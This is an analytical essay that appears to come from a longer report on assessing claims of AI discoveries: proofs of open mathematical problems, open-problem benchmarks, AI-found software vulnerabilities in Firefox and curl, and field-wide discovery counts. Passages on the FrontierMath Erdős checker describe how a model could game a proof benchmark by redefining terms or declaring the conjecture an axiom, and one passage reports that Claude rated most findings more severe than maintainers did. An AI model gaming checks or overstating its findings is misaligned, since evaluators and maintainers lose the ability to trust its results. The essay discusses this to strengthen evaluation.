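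When a discovery has both a written proof and a formal one, the two may not match. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem as stated in Lean, but it can't guarantee that the written argument is correct. Written arguments can contain mistakes, and OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts it released in October because of a shared sign error.

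Lean can't show whether a result is new, how many attempts it took, how much people helped or how often such results appear anyway. It accepted a proof of Problem 397 fourteen years after the problem appeared in a contest. It would also accept a proof copied from a colleague's unpublished draft, or one that a model found on its ten-thousandth attempt after an expert supplied the main idea.

### Evidence gathered without controls

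Tao's complaint about what announcements leave out is part of a broader criticism. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao argues that most of the evidence about AI's mathematical abilities was gathered without scientific controls, and that the incentives of those who announce results have little to do with science. Tao adds that people sometimes confuse whether a claim about AI is true with whether they want it to be true.

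The criticism applies most clearly to the August results, because OpenAI chose the problems, chose which results to announce and reported a cost but not the number of failures. The criticism applies less to the Riemann hypothesis, because other people had singled out that problem long before. Controls are hardly necessary for the narrow question of whether an AI system was involved in producing a correct proof.

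Controls would be most useful for measuring what the AI system and the people each contributed. Researchers could give the same problems to experts with the system, experts without it, and the system alone. They can't repeat the Riemann case this way now that the proof is public, but they could use a set of less famous problems. Tao's criticism is compatible with believing that AI systems are very capable, and in much of his essay he assumes that a reasonably strong claim about their capability is true.

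### Can outsiders test a claim of reasoning?

*LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (Mossel, 2026) raises a broader objection. It argues that claims of AI reasoning currently fail Karl Popper's requirement that a scientific claim be refutable. A proof might come from reasoning, or it might be a reworded copy of something in the training data, possibly from another language. Outsiders can't search the data to find out. Without a transcript, they also can't tell how much of the argument came from the prompts. Developers keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat the experiment. No one knows what the same researchers would have achieved without AI.

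Mossel also describes how a false claim of novelty can arise without anyone lying. The user asks the model whether a result is new, gets the answer that a search didn't find it, and announces it as new.

His remedy is to make public the training code, a searchable copy of the training data, the model, and the complete record of prompts and replies for every discovery credited to an AI system. He considers the data the most important and says that no major commercial model meets that requirement, although IBM has released the data for its Granite models.

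Mossel's argument seems too strong about newness. Bloom refuted Weil's claim in October 2025 by pointing to published solutions, and others refuted the claims about Problems 333 and 397 in the same way. None of them needed access to the training data. When many experts have looked for an earlier solution to a famous problem and found none, an AI is unlikely to have copied its solution from an obscure source. This is especially unlikely for the Riemann hypothesis, since an earlier proof would have been one of the most important documents in mathematics.

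The argument also depends on a sharp contrast between reasoning and plagiarism. The unit-distance disproof combined published techniques, some without credit, to prove a theorem that nobody had proved before. People can disagree about whether to call that reasoning or recombination with poor citation and still agree that the model can produce such theorems, so claims about its capability don't depend on the label.

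Mossel is more persuasive about unpublished ideas and human help. In the Navier–Stokes dispute, searchable training data would show whether the model had trained on Buckmaster's work, and a full record of prompts would show whether anyone at OpenAI had steered the agents towards his approach. A conversation between colleagues might not appear in either, but records of prompts would still be a large improvement. Mossel considers transcripts the easiest of his four requirements to meet. For the August results, OpenAI released the model's narration of its thinking, which is useful but doesn't replace a record of what people told it.

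### Which claims the announcements support

Problem 728 is evidence that a model available to the public in early 2026 could sometimes settle a minor open problem when a user worded the prompt carefully. The unit-distance disproof is evidence of much greater ability. If OpenAI's account of the human help is accurate, its model at least once refuted a conjecture that experts had studied for decades, without a person supplying the mathematics. The August results extend this to several other fields, although some of the proofs relied on important recent work by people.

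The Navier–Stokes result shows that a very large team of agents can prove a major theorem within days, perhaps with a hint about the approach. The Riemann proof shows that Claude and an expert can together solve a problem that had been open for 167 years. It doesn't show that Claude could have done so alone or with an average mathematician.

These cases don't show how often the systems succeed. The ten results of August could have come from attempts at 20 problems, a success rate of 50%, or at 4,000, a rate of 0.25%. The number of ideas Claude tried before its side result and the number of agents OpenAI used describe the effort behind particular successes, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate.

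The cases also do not show which company has the better model. OpenAI announced the first Navier–Stokes proof, and an Anthropic employee announced the Riemann proof, but the two projects differed in their problems, their budgets and the expertise of the people involved. To compare the models, someone would have to give both the same problems and help, and report every failure.

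## Unsolved problem lists with every attempt counted

A tester can collect the attempt counts that announcements leave out by choosing a set of unsolved problems in advance, having each system try all of them under the same conditions, and publishing every result, including the failures. If a program checks the solutions, nobody has to read hundreds of wrong proofs. Each success counts toward a benchmark score and is also a discovery. Because the problems have no published answers, none can have leaked beforehand.

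Testers have to choose the problems before seeing which ones a system can solve. Otherwise they are selecting successes, just like a company that announces its ten best results.

### Sweeps of existing lists

The easiest way to get a fixed set of problems is to use somebody else's list. The Google study did this early in 2026 with 700 problems from Bloom's list. It used Aletheia, a research agent that is built on the Gemini Deep Think model and writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language. Of the 13 problems that the researchers counted as addressed, eight already had solutions. Liu credits Aletheia with solving four of the other five on its own.

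Four out of 700, or 0.6%, is a better measure of Aletheia's success rate on open problems than 13 out of 700, or 1.9%, because most of the 13 were successful literature searches. Both percentages divide by 700, which includes problems that somebody had already solved, and there may be more of these than the eight that were found. Both also depend on Aletheia's judgment of its own proofs, and it may have rejected some correct ones.

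George Tsoukalas and colleagues avoided the problem of self-judgement by using Lean. They ran a proof-search agent on all 353 Erdős problem statements then in Formal Conjectures, an open-source library of unsolved problems written in Lean. The agent resolved nine, or 2.5%.

According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the nine proofs belong to only seven problems, because the library splits some problems into parts and includes easier and harder variants. The agent clearly solved four of the seven. Whether it solved a fifth depends on what Erdős meant by "density", since it disproved one reading and proved another, while a third is still open. For the last two, it settled some of the parts or only a variant. Lean guarantees that all nine proofs are correct, but not that the statements they prove are the real problems.

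### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased internal model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) says they report progress on 372 problems. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* had announced that an internal model, apparently the same one, had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. That number alone could have come from attempts at 200 problems or at 20,000. With the October release, OpenAI also said it had tried about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

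If each of the 372 groups of papers settles one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of the problems it tried. That rate is probably too high, because Liu reports that about half of the results were unverified at release. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the company had Lean proofs for many of the results and would add more. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes the company's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". If only the verified half were right, the success rate would be a little under 5%.

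The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts that shared the sign error, and Liu adds that it revised fourteen more within days. Three out of 722 is a small share, but a count this early depends mostly on how much people had checked by then.

Liu also reports that OSVerify, a system in which one AI agent proposes errors in a proof and another tests whether they are real, found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI manuscripts. Liu helped develop OSVerify, and a mistake in a manuscript doesn't always invalidate the theorem. Unless the 11 were a random sample, they can't be used to estimate how common mistakes are in the other 711. But the mistakes found are a good reason not to treat the unformalized results as settled.

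According to OpenAI, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Because this is an average over results, it doesn't show how much computing went into the roughly 3,600 problems that produced none. OpenAI also chose the 4,000 problems itself and ran the model privately. The release is much better evidence of a success rate than the ten results of August, but it doesn't compare the model with any other company's.

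### Sixty-eight hard conjectures

FrontierMath Erdős, the test that Adamczewski and Bloom published in September 2026, does allow such comparisons. Bloom went through the 652 problems still open on his site and picked the ones that seemed hardest and most interesting. He set no target number and no upper limit on difficulty, and he avoided problems whose solution would immediately solve another on the list. But seven of the chosen problems concern Sidon sets (sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum), so one new idea about these sets could conceivably settle several problems.

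The test has 68 conjectures but only 65 problems. Three of the conjectures come from the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which asks for the fewest colours needed to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians knew the answer was 5, 6 or 7, so the test has a conjecture for each. A model that proved one of them could easily disprove the other two and earn three points, more than any model earned in the main run. OpenAI's October release includes a result titled "The Euclidean plane cannot be colored with five colors". If it is correct, the answer isn't 5, which settles one of the 68 conjectures.

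Each attempt had a 72-hour limit as well as the $300 budget, and a model could succeed by proving either the conjecture or its negation. The model could use Lean, other mathematical software and an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

A program called Comparator then checked any proof the model submitted, using a separate, clean copy of Lean. Comparator guards against cheating as well as mistakes. For example, a model could redefine a term to make the conjecture trivially true, or declare the conjecture an axiom. Comparator requires the statement and every definition behind it to match the trusted originals, and allows only Lean's three standard axioms. It then has Lean's small trusted core check the whole proof again.

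GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, 74 and 126. Four models solved none: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom applied the $300 limit using the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much, and its failed attempts had really used $545 to $572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by counting only solutions that had cost at most $300 at the true prices, which excluded a $405 disproof of problem 1. With a limit of $500, Astra would have scored three. Even with this correction, the error may have affected the results, because Astra's budget tool still showed about $140 remaining when it had really spent $300. Astra might have worked differently if the tool had shown that the budget was about to run out.

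### How uncertain the scores are

Two successes are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If the 68 conjectures were a random sample of similar problems, Astra's score would be compatible with a true success rate from about 0.4% to 10%. (A system with a 0.4% rate would solve two or more about 3% of the time, and a system with a 10% rate would solve two or fewer about as often.) A score of zero is compatible with a rate of up to about 4%, so the totals alone can't rule out that any one of the other models is as good as Astra.

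For these problems, Astra's repeat attempts are more informative than the totals. The attempts used different budgets and harness versions, so their results aren't a second benchmark score.

| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405, $1,384 |
| 74 | Colouring graphs that are nearly two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
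| 126 | Prime factors of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees inside graphs | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Edges a graph can have without containing a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The five success rates (1/2 + 1 + 1 + 1/3 + 1/3) add up to about 3.2, so with larger budgets Astra would probably solve about three of the 68 problems in a single pass, though not always the same three. This is very different from a 3% chance on every problem, because someone working on problem 74 would get a solution every time, while someone working on most of the others would probably get nothing, however often they asked.

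The costs show how misleading counting only successes can be. The 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600 in total, while all the attempts together cost more than $220,000. A developer who reported only the cheapest success for each problem could truthfully announce five solved conjectures for about $1,600. OpenAI's figure of $2,000 for its ten August results seems to be a number of this kind.

Spending more helped only a little. Astra had already disproved problem 1 in the original run, and further attempts costing around $200,000 added only problems 548 and 571. Some of that money was spent solving the same problems again, so the cost of each additional solution might be lower in a test designed to measure it.

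### What kind of solutions these were

Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and is probably the oldest open problem he left. The task is to choose n different positive whole numbers, none larger than N, so that no two subsets have the same sum. The powers of two from 1 to 2ⁿ⁻¹ work, and they make N half of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that N can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best construction before Astra's got N down to about 22% of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by proving that, with enough numbers, N can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ.

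After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought that Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 used three distinct arguments, and that its four proofs of problem 126 also used three. This is useful evidence against a leak, because a model repeating a solution from its training data would be unlikely to produce three different ones. A literature search can't rule out a leak, since the model could have trained on someone's unpublished solution.

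The proof of problem 548 is short enough to outline. Vera Sós and Erdős conjectured in 1962 that a graph with n vertices and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges must contain every tree with k vertices. Astra's proof puts the vertices in every possible order and counts the cases in which the first vertex shares an edge with a later one. If the graph has m edges, the total is 2m(n − 1)!. The harder step is to show by induction that if some tree with k vertices is missing from the graph, this total can't exceed (k − 2)n!. Dividing both by 2(n − 1)! gives

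m ≤ (k − 2)n/2

so a graph with more edges than that must contain every such tree.

A standard collection of Erdős's graph problems called this conjecture "one of the most tantalizing" in its field. Mathematicians had proved many special cases but missed a short proof for over sixty years. Bloom thinks the proof of problem 571 is the most difficult of the five, and that experts will need time to work out how it relates to earlier research.

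### Tests without formal proofs

Other tests use open problems whose solution is an object or formula that is hard to find but easy for a program to check, so no one has to write a proof in Lean. HorizonMath has 101 such problems, and Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems has 50.

| Test | Problems | What counts as a solution |
|---|---|---|
| HorizonMath | 101 | A formula or object that passes a program's check |
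| FrontierMath: Open Problems | 50 | An object that passes a program written for that problem |
| OEIS Open | 492 | A Lean proof or disproof |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | A Lean proof or disproof |

An answer can pass a program's check without being proved correct. Some HorizonMath problems ask for an exact formula for a number that mathematicians know only to many decimal places, and the program accepts a formula that matches those digits. But two different numbers can match to many digits, as e^(π√163) matches a whole number to about 30 digits without being equal to it. HorizonMath therefore says that such formulas are best regarded as conjectures until somebody proves them. The benchmark also needs a language model to reject answers that cheat, for instance by writing out the known digits as a constant.

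A checking program can also reject correct answers. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two of its open problems because their programs wouldn't have recognised correct solutions reliably enough.

Some of the tasks are probably impossible, too. If Epoch AI is right that 10–40% of its open problems have no solution of the required kind, a system that solved 10 of the 50 would have a score of 20%, but it would have solved somewhere between 22% and 33% of the problems that can be solved. FrontierMath Erdős largely avoids this, because a system can score by proving a conjecture false, as Astra did with problems 1 and 74. (A few conjectures might still be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms.)

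The tests that rely on checkable objects also leave out most of mathematics, since most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement. Their advantage is that a model can't fail them just because it couldn't translate a correct argument into Lean.

OEIS Open contains 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a catalogue of number patterns. Software translated them into Lean, and their importance is uncertain. The large number of problems makes OEIS Open useful for comparing harnesses. Adamczewski tried giving models a collection of papers and a more elaborate harness on these problems, but neither improved accuracy over a basic harness with few tools.

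### How hard the problems were

A success rate depends on the list as much as on the system. A system might solve half of the open problems nobody has seriously tried, but only 1% of those that experts have tried and failed to solve. It would score 5.9% on a list where 10% of the problems were neglected, and 1.5% if only 1% were. So we can't tell which model is better by comparing OpenAI's 9% of 4,000 problems with Astra's 3% of 68.

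Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which announced the pilot version of its open-problem test, noted that nobody knew how significant the first Erdős problems solved by AI systems were, or how hard people had tried to solve them. Epoch AI responded by collecting problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. It also sorts them into tiers of significance based on mathematicians' opinions, as Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains.

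Bloom had criticised the use of his site as a benchmark because its problems vary so much in difficulty, importance and the effort people have put into them. He tried to fix that by selecting 68 of them, but he calls the selection "a very personal and subjective judgement". The short proof of problem 548 shows that even a well-informed person can badly misjudge how hard the easiest solution is.

Before most of the AI-assisted solutions appeared, Bloom's site recorded five or six solutions a month. At that pace, people would settle about one of his 68 conjectures every two months if these were as easy, on average, as the 652 open problems he chose them from. They are much harder, so the true rate is presumably far lower. Astra solved two of them in less than a day each.

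The four models that scored zero made 272 attempts in total, with the same harness, papers and checker as Astra. If the literature had contained easily overlooked solutions, or if models could fool Comparator, one of them might well have scored. Their failures therefore make it more likely that Astra's two successes came from its own mathematical ability.

### Next to an ordinary benchmark

On FrontierMath Tier 4, whose research-level questions have known answers, Astra scored 97.6%, and Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 both scored 87.8%. On the 68 open conjectures, Astra scored 3% and both Fable models scored zero. Astra ranked first on both tests, but nobody could have predicted the conjecture scores from the Tier 4 scores.

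Part of the gap may be due to Lean, since Tier 4 requires only a final answer. But the problems are also very different. Whoever wrote a Tier 4 question has already found the answer, usually within weeks, whereas many mathematicians had spent decades failing to solve the Erdős problems. A high score on Tier 4 is therefore weak evidence that a model can solve open problems. A model that solves none of the open problems could still be excellent at research-level questions that somebody can already answer.

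### The price of hard problems

Success on harder problems is more impressive, but there are fewer successes to count. A tester would need about 750 problems for each model to distinguish reliably between one that solves 3% of them and one that solves 6%, or somewhat fewer if the better model solved nearly everything the other did. Bloom's site has fewer open problems than that, and at $300 per attempt the test would cost about $225,000 per model. Easier problems would allow a finer ranking, but it would again be unclear whether anyone had really tried to solve them.

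A problem also becomes less useful for testing once its proof is public, because later models may train on it. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest leaving solved conjectures out of later comparisons. This keeps leaked proofs from affecting the scores, but it is unfair to the model that solved the missing problems. If a tester removed the five that Astra has solved, Astra would necessarily score zero on the remaining 63. A newer model that solved one of those would appear to have overtaken Astra, even if it couldn't have solved any of the five. The remaining problems would also be harder on average, so equal scores in different years wouldn't mean equal ability.

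A strict checker also gives no credit for some valuable work. Mathematicians would consider it major progress to show that one of these conjectures implies a famous unsolved one, such as the Collatz conjecture, but this wouldn't count on the test. The test doesn't measure the ability to find good questions either. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the statements of crucial lemmas "is often much more difficult than proving them". Bloom and Erdős had already chosen the statements that the models had to prove in FrontierMath Erdős.

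## New software vulnerabilities and field-wide discovery counts

In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was close to solving every task in CyberGym, a benchmark of known software flaws, and Anthropic wanted a harder test. It collected known flaws from old versions of the Firefox browser, and its next model, Opus 4.6, reproduced a high percentage of them. But Anthropic didn't know how far to trust this result, because some of those flaws might have been in the model's training data. The company then had the model search the current version of Firefox for flaws that nobody had reported.

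When an AI system finds an unknown software flaw, the discovery is attractive evidence of capability for much the same reasons as a solved open problem. There is no published answer to memorise, and outsiders can check the finding. The program's maintainers are especially good judges because they know the code and gain nothing by exaggerating what the system found.

Software flaws are far more common than solutions to famous conjectures. Mozilla fixed roughly 20 to 30 security bugs in Firefox each month in 2025. Finding one flaw in a large program is weak evidence of unusual ability unless experts have already searched that code thoroughly.

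Many new flaws also resemble old ones. In 2024, Google's Big Sleep agent found an unknown flaw in the database program SQLite. Big Sleep's developers had given it recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related problems that might remain. This approach is now common. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free data-transfer tool that runs in billions of devices. He writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that whenever the project announces flaws and their fixes, "an army of AI-using researchers" starts looking for similar mistakes. In an earlier post, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he wrote that he had not seen any AI report a new kind of flaw. So these discoveries can be new to the world and to the model without involving new ideas.

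### Known flaws and planted flaws

*CyberGym* (2025) contains 1,507 known flaws from 188 projects. In the main task, a model gets a description of a flaw and the unrepaired code, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. Because of the description, the model can skip most of the searching. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) requires models to find, demonstrate and repair flaws themselves. It uses 920 known flaws in projects with a median of about 613,000 lines of code. Both benchmarks count failures, but people had already found all these flaws, so a model may have trained on reports of them.

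DARPA, the American defence research agency, avoided most of this problem in its AI Cyber Challenge by planting new flaws. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers wrote most of the 63 planted flaws by hand, modelling them on old ones (Zhang, Park and colleagues, *SoK*, 2026). Together, the systems found 54 (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), they also found 18 real flaws that the organisers hadn't planted, one of which the maintainers discovered and repaired at about the same time.

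Only the planted flaws provide a success rate. The 18 real flaws found can't be turned into one, because nobody knows how many the 54 million lines of code contained. DARPA originally gave the number of planted flaws as 70, which would have made the success rate 77%.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how many of the planted flaws could be found by fuzzing, an older method in which a program feeds another program huge numbers of altered inputs and watches for crashes. Without a language model, fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws. The test favored fuzzing because the researchers aimed it at the parts of each project that contained flaws. The competing systems still found at least 20 flaws that fuzzing missed, which is better evidence of what language models added than their total of 54.

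The final scores are poor evidence of which system was best at finding flaws. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to the runner-up's 219.4, but Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to reliability. One project needed about a terabyte of disk space, and this probably disabled two of the other systems. (Several of the researchers work at Georgia Tech, which was part of Team Atlanta.)

The AIxCC teams spent about $359,000 in total, or roughly $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws they found, including the cost of repairs. DARPA reported an average cost of about $152 per task, but Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that this was the cost per successful submission, and several teams could submit the same flaw.

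### What Claude found in Firefox

Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to look for bugs in the current version of Firefox. In about two weeks, the model scanned nearly 6,000 files and produced 112 reports. Mozilla classed 22 of them as security vulnerabilities, including 14 of high severity. This is strong evidence that AI can find new vulnerabilities, because Firefox is among the most carefully tested programs in the world.

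Anthropic also tested whether Opus 4.6 could turn those flaws into working attacks, which is a harder task. In several hundred runs costing about $4,000 in total, the model succeeded with only two, and only after Anthropic had switched off some of the browser's protections. Someone who heard only about the 22 vulnerabilities might have assumed that the model was as good at exploiting vulnerabilities as at finding them.

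Mozilla then built its own harness and tried Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had withheld from general release. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 bugs the model had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high, 80 moderate and 11 low. It rates a bug high when the bug causes certain kinds of crash, even if nobody has built a working attack.

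Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the 271 bugs are more than ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox. This is weak evidence that Mythos Preview is ten times better, because Mozilla had greatly improved its harness in the meantime and was running many searches in parallel. Mozilla credits both the models and the harness for the change.

People's contribution is also easy to miss. Anthropic says it prompted Mythos Preview with little more than a request to find a vulnerability in the program. But Mozilla's engineers chose which parts of the code to search, built software to remove duplicates, and checked the results. More than 100 people contributed code to the wider effort, including the repairs. Mythos Preview may well be able to find serious flaws with a simple prompt, but it cannot secure a browser by itself.

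According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Mozilla said it had seen no bug that "an elite human researcher" couldn't have found. The achievement was finding so many so quickly. Mozilla's records also show that the model tried many times to use one route that human researchers had used in the past, but failed each time because Mozilla had since redesigned that part of the browser.

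### How many reports maintainers accept

Announcements usually give the number of real flaws but not the number of false reports. A system that produces ten reports for every real flaw takes up much more of maintainers' time than one that produces two. Both numbers are available for several cases.

| Reports | Number | Accepted as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 on Firefox, early 2026 | 112 | 22 (20%) |
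| Mythos Preview on curl, May 2026 | 5 | 1 (20%) |
| Trail of Bits on curl, June 2026 | 22 | 1 (5%) |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner on curl, November 2026 | 45 | 5 (11%) |

Stenberg (2026) notes in *Daniel's week, June 12, 2026* that Trail of Bits, a security company, was presumably using OpenAI's models. These percentages aren't the models' error rates. Mozilla had asked Anthropic to send all its findings without checking each one, and most of the other 90 reports still described real bugs. In the November batch for curl, 36 of the 40 rejected reports described ordinary bugs, three described nothing wrong, and one recommended a change that would have created the flaw it reported. Curl had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability.

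Anthropic reports a much higher rate. Its public dashboard for open-source software (Anthropic, 2026) shows that Claude models had identified 37,966 possible flaws by 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009 (94%) to be valid. Anthropic explains in *About this dashboard* (2026) that the valid findings include duplicates and bugs that the maintainers won't fix.

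The 94% and curl's 11% may both be right, because the firms may have mostly checked whether a bug was real, while Stenberg's team checked whether it could plausibly hurt anyone. In the November batch, 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified a real problem of some kind. If the different criteria explain the gap, there is good evidence that Claude's reports are usually accurate, but not that they usually describe serious vulnerabilities.

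Severity ratings support the same conclusion. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude had rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers had given those ratings to 51.3% of the same findings. Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them, and totals on the dashboard that didn't match the detailed records.

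By November, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, or about 12%. In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that the company was asking people to trust data it wouldn't release. Anthropic attributes the slow patching to overloaded maintainers, some of whom have asked it to slow down. That is plausible, but most of the findings still lack the confirmation that makes a flaw such good evidence.

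The dashboard has one useful safeguard. When Anthropic can't yet safely describe a finding, it publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the details. Once the details are public, anyone can recalculate the hash to check that the company hasn't changed them.

### One flaw in curl

A small number of finds is hard to interpret, as the curl case shows. Stenberg had expected a long list from Mythos Preview. When its five "confirmed" vulnerabilities turned out to be one minor flaw, he concluded that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing. He acknowledged, though, that other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so the easier flaws were gone.

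A single find could therefore mean that the model was weak or that curl had few flaws left. Later discoveries make the second explanation unlikely. Five weeks after the scan, curl had 18 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, and in October Stenberg announced another 22 (*All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, 2026), including the first high-severity one since 2023. Most of these flaws were probably already in the code in May, so the scan missed many of them. But it was only one scan, run by someone Stenberg doesn't name, and a different harness or a second attempt might have found more.

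### Counting everyone's discoveries

In its note *How much has discovery accelerated?* (14 August 2026), METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, looked for changes in the total rate of discovery, regardless of who made the discoveries or what tools they used. AI agents collected the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

Statisticians estimate the toll of an epidemic in a similar way, by comparing the number of deaths with the number they would normally expect. This works even when death certificates don't name the disease. Likewise, a total count of discovered vulnerabilities doesn't depend on which successes a company chooses to announce, and it can be compared with past counts. The total would not change if AI systems were only finding flaws that people would have found that month anyway.

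The number of discoveries changed a great deal in software. The table shows the number of published vulnerabilities, and the last column compares the 2026 pace with all of 2025.

| Software | 2025 | 2026 so far | Counted up to | Change in yearly pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| curl | 9 | 36 | 24 June | 8 times |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 | 5 August | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 | 4 August | 2.8 times |
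| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 | 11 August | 2.5 times |

The rise in curl vulnerabilities was sustained. By November, the project had confirmed 81 for the year, despite taking July off from vulnerability reports. It had published 188 in its entire history up to May.

Curl and OpenSSL are unusual because so many people were using AI to search them for vulnerabilities. The main American database of vulnerabilities in all software is a better guide to the effect on software in general. By early August, its 2026 total had matched the total for all of 2025, a rise in pace of about 70%.

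In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck counted 45% more published vulnerabilities than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers are known to have exploited. Perhaps many of the additional flaws don't matter much. Of the 15 curl flaws that METR could link to AI, 12 were of low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. But attackers often begin using a flaw months after its publication, and maintainers may have fixed many serious flaws before attackers could use them. The exploitation figures aren't yet enough to distinguish between these explanations.

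### What else could raise the counts

The total number of flaws found can rise because people are searching more, even if AI models are no better at finding them. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would donate up to $100 million in access to Mythos Preview for security work, and other companies have similar programmes. If people had spent that much on older methods, they would have found more flaws too.

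Curl's figures are some evidence that more searching doesn't fully explain the rise in discoveries. Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) states that reports were arriving at about twice their 2025 rate and confirmed vulnerabilities at eight times their 2025 rate, so reports had become far more likely to be right. However, AISLE's *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* mentions that curl had stopped paying for reports because of AI-generated spam. This probably deterred many people who sent worthless reports, so the amount of serious searching may have more than doubled.

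Credits are a poor guide to AI's share of discoveries. METR found signs of AI use in only 37 of the 342 Firefox vulnerabilities. But Mozilla groups bugs found by its own staff into shared entries, and three of the published entries for Firefox 150 cover 316 bugs. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, more than METR's total for seven months. Mozilla says its AI harness found about 345 of those, or four-fifths. The remaining 78 or so came from outside reports and older methods. That is about three times the usual monthly total for 2025, either because outsiders were also using AI or because everyone was looking harder.

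Disclosure practices also affect the figures. Microsoft publishes its vulnerabilities in monthly batches when it fixes them, which may be long after someone found them. Curl's stricter standard for low-severity flaws will reduce its future counts even if AI tools keep improving.

Total counts are also poor evidence about any particular model. They support the claim that people using AI tools now find many more software flaws than people did before, but they don't show whether Claude or GPT contributed more, or how often either succeeds when someone runs it on a new program.

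### Mathematics since August

METR thought mathematics had probably sped up but found this harder to measure. The number of new combinatorics papers on the main preprint server roughly doubled between January and July 2026, from 377 to 743 a month, but a paper isn't necessarily a discovery. Solutions to Erdős problems also seem to have become more frequent. METR dated each solution by the year of the paper cited for it, although Bloom warns against using his site this way. The rate had also risen in 2024, for which METR has no good explanation.

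METR also checked five lists of open problems that mathematicians had drawn up in advance. From January to mid-August 2026, AI contributed to three solutions to problems on these lists. METR called this weak evidence of acceleration. One solution was the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is on Stephen Smale's 1998 list. The other two were for problems on Ben Green's list of 100, and one of them settled only half a problem. People had solved 13 of Green's problems between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year, so two or three in eight months is only a small increase.

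METR considered the seven Millennium Prize problems too sparse a list to be useful, since mathematicians had solved only one since 2000. Then AI-assisted proofs settled the Navier–Stokes problem in September and the Riemann hypothesis in November. At the old rate of one solution in 26 years, the chance of at least two between METR's note and early December would have been about one in 14,000. A single earlier solution is a shaky basis for a rate, but even if the true rate had been five times as high, the chance would have been about one in 600. So METR's cautious conclusion about mathematics now looks too weak, at least for the most famous problems. (Both proofs also settle problems on Smale's list, and the Riemann hypothesis was on the list that David Hilbert presented in 1900.)

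Some lists show no such change. The Open Problems Project has 78 questions in computational geometry. People had solved 13 by 2010 and only four more by August 2026, and none of them are credited to AI.

### The missing optimisation records

METR examined seven long-running measures of progress in optimisation (finding faster or more efficient methods) and found no clear acceleration in any of them. This is METR's most puzzling result, because AI companies have announced many such improvements. In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues also reported new records on all five of the optimisation problems they attempted, at little cost.

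Two of the seven measures track how quickly people can train a small language model and an image classifier. AI had contributed to both. For example, a system from the company Hiverge cut the image classifier's record training time of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, but METR notes that earlier improvements had been just as large. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of a change in that rate. The other four cover data compression, two collections of planning and scheduling problems, and the theoretical speed of matrix multiplication.

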